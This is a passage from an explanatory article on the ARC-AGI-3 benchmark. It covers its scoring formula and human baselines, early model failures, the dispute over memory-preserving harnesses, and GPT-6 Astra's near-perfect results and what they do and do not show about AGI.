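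With the shortest possible programs, the rule therefore rejects a pair only if a single program solves both games without extra code. Real programs are longer than necessary, which makes the rule somewhat stricter, but games that share most of their mechanics could still pass. The designers also reviewed every concept and tried to avoid repetition, so the variety of the suite depends more on their judgement than on this formula.

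### What a score of 100% means

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs on first contact with a game. The score for a completed level is

(human baseline ÷ player's number of actions)²,

with a cap of 115%. A system that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A total of 60% could therefore mean that a system finished every game rather slowly, or that it played some very well and got stuck in others.

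To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level at the first attempt.

The baseline for a level was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best player, but it is now the median among players who completed the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest route, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the cap for each level from 100% to 115%, so that one slow level no longer spoils the score of an otherwise excellent game. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

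The higher cap also lets a system score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize describes 100% as matching or beating that baseline on every level. For example, suppose a system takes twice the baseline number of actions on the first of five levels and reaches the cap on the rest. Its weighted average is (0.25 + 14 × 1.15)/15, or 109%, which the limit for a whole game reduces to 100%.

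The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. In ARC Prize's results for the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on these games. The 100% figure describes the group better than its typical member, as in H-ARC, where nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person but the average person failed many.

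The median also leaves out people who got stuck. In the game that only two people finished, the baseline for the last level depends on those two. Leaving out the others probably makes the baseline harder to beat than a typical person's performance, although a baseline from so few players is also less reliable.

### How models failed in the spring

At launch, the four leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.50% on the semi-private games. Shortly afterwards, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. It also examined 160 recordings of the two models playing public games.

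The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what the effect was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth action that one key rotated the bucket and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint, but it never combined the two into a plan and scored 0%. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply.

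A third failure shows why passing one level proves little. Opus completed the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The belief was wrong but happened to work on that layout. The second level required pushing objects and matching their shapes, and Opus built on its mistaken idea instead of dropping it. An author who tested only the first level would have wrongly concluded that the model had learned the rule.

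AI coding agents did much of this analysis by comparing the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 did not normally reveal its reasoning, so ARC Prize prompted it differently for the analysis. The examples therefore show what can go wrong, but they are less useful for estimating how often each failure occurred.

### The dispute over harnesses

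The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses. ARC Prize originally required official tests to use one minimal harness for every model, with no tools and a short prompt saying that the model was playing a game and should try to win. Its main concern was that people could build their own knowledge of the games into the harness. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

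A more informative test used a harness from Duke University that let Claude Opus 4.6 write Python code to search and transform its record of the game. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that strategies built around known games don't carry over to new ones, and that neither perception nor the input format was holding the models back.

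The second conclusion goes further than the evidence. The grid's text contains every cell, and the 97.1% result confirms that the model could use that information with suitable software. But code can pick out objects and compare frames exactly, which may be what the model struggled to do by reading thousands of numbers. People in the human study saw pictures instead of text. To isolate the effect of format, a researcher would have to give the same model the same games as text and as pictures, with the same memory and no code.

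OpenAI objected to a different part of the harness in July 2026. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after each action and removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 frames at once. It could still read a list of recent moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

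OpenAI kept the reasoning between actions and summarised old messages, which it calls "compaction", instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI changed both settings together in its headline comparison, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

François Chollet, who created ARC, replied that general settings available to every user of a model are fair, while software made for the benchmark is not. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted that providers would then use different settings, as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. The comparison in that article's title is weaker than it looks, because Claude Opus 5's 30.2% was an official score, which means it came from the semi-private games, while OpenAI's 38.3% came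 from the public ones.

It isn't clear whether the public or private games are easier. The launch paper describes the private games as much harder, but ARC Prize, in its current testing policy, expects higher scores on the semi-private games than on the public ones. With the original harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, which fits the launch paper better.

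ARC Prize now reports two official conditions. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the provider's own memory features, such as retained reasoning and compaction. The second condition is closer to a person's situation in one important respect, because people don't immediately forget why they made a move.

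### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These are its scores on the semi-private games for each level of reasoning effort, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
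| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best scores differ by 37 points, more than a third of the scale, and the gap reaches 80 points at the same effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. This is probably because the Standard harness makes the model work out much of the game again at each step, so the model benefits from more thinking each time. Low effort did worse than none, but this may be chance because ARC Prize runs each test only once.

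The Standard scores can't reflect a limit on Astra's ability to learn the rules, because the same model learned nearly all of them when it kept its reasoning. The 99.9% is a score for the model and its memory system together. The memory system comes with the product and was not designed for these games, so the score is much better evidence of general ability than a score from software built around ARC-AGI-3.

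Later models narrowed the gap with the Standard harness. Faisal reports these results, which ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking depends on the condition. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with the Provider Adapter. Reporting results from only one condition could mislead readers about which model learns new games best.

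### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected that even an AI system that solved a game would still need much more exploration than a person. That prediction was wrong for Astra, which is one of the strongest results in favour of human-level learning on these games.

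The number of actions a player takes depends on both how quickly it discovers the rules and how short a route it then finds to the goal. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count reasoning or calculation as actions, so a system that has worked out the rules can simulate many routes before it moves. Suppose a person uses 10 actions to explore and 30 to reach the goal, while a system uses 20 and 12. The system takes eight fewer actions in total, although it needed twice as much exploration. To compare learning alone, a benchmark author could let each player explore, ask it to predict the results of particular moves, and record how much experience it needed to answer correctly.

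The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. A person's attempt cost about $13, most of which paid for their time and willingness to take part. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. On these games, Astra meets the efficiency part of that definition if efficiency is measured in actions, but not if it is measured by the cost of a test.

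### A notation that the model made for itself

ARC Prize's recordings of Astra include the notes it carried from one move to the next, written in a shorthand that changes with the game. In s5i5, where the player turns and stretches coloured bars, the notes list each bar's length and the position of the button that controls it. Plans appear as strings of operations, such as "retract10 to2", in which 10 is the bar's colour number. In wa30, where the player carries objects, the notes record the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player is holding anything.

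Nobody gave Astra these categories. The grid shows only coloured cells, so Astra had to decide that length mattered in one game and what it was carrying mattered in another. This is close to what a suite with changing properties is meant to test. Depeweg and colleagues' program could describe pictures only in a vocabulary its designers fixed in advance, while Astra chose its terms after seeing the game. Astra also turned the effects of single actions into a model it could plan with, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do with the bucket and the paint.

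This interpretation calls for caution. The published examples come from public games, which could have been in Astra's training data, and ARC Prize selected them because they were striking. ARC Prize reports similar behaviour in other models but doesn't measure how often it happens or how closely it correlates with success. The notes also can't contain everything the model uses, since Astra's score rose by at least 36 points when the harness preserved its hidden reasoning and summarised old messages.

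An author could test the role of the notes by giving them to a copy of the model that has not seen the game and checking whether it plays better than one given notes of the same length from another game. The author could also change a single entry, such as the length of a bar, and see whether the next move changes to match. Renumbering the colours, which can also expose shortcuts on ConceptARC, should change only the colour numbers in the plan.

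Some custom harnesses produce similar representations by design. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe Schema, a harness in which a model first identifies the objects and their properties. The model then writes the rules of the game as a program, checks its predictions against what has happened, and plans within the program. Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13% under the official harness.

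These scores are somewhat inflated, because Schema replayed any game with a score below 80, using a stronger model or a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. They still show that models from the middle of 2026 could represent the public games well when the software prompted them to, but people had supplied the strategy of choosing objects, writing rules and testing them. Astra's shorthand is better evidence of an independent ability, because the Standard harness included no such instructions.

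Other systems also got large gains from the software around the model. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open model without internet access, on a single graphics card with a nine-hour limit. The agents tried short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. The system did not train on the test games, and it scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this score to many design and training choices together, so it can't show how much the written rules contributed.

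ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the guards' patrols and compare its predictions with what it saw. Each program added something the earlier ones had left out, so the representation grew as new rules appeared in the game. The people in the human study had neither code nor a notepad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

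### Progress towards generalisation, or AGI?

ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It had already said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its definition of AGI refers to any skill that people can acquire, so success on 55 games can't establish that a system is AGI, although a single failure can show that it isn't.

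The more specific reason is that the games are closed and deterministic. Each has a fixed set of rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A player can therefore learn what an action does in a given situation by observing it once. If an action worked only some of the time, a player would need about 25 attempts to tell an 80% success rate from a 50% one with a 5% risk of error either way. Some games also let the player undo a move, which is often impossible outside a game.

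All the games draw on the same short list of core knowledge, so a system might pass by combining familiar ideas about objects, space and movement. This limits what success shows, but people also solve the games by combining familiar ideas, and the foundation chose this knowledge because it expects everyone to have it. This limit would matter more if models failed on new games outside the list that untrained people could still learn.

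The results rule out some stronger forms of scepticism. By September a general-purpose model could learn almost every private game without instructions, usually in fewer actions than the median person who finished. In March it had been reasonable to argue that leading models could not learn an unfamiliar game this way, and scores below 1% seemed to support this. Those scores measured the models of the time together with a harness that made them forget, and were a poor guide to what later models could learn.

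Scores in the competition for open systems that run offline can still improve. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of discovering rules that a designer has built in.
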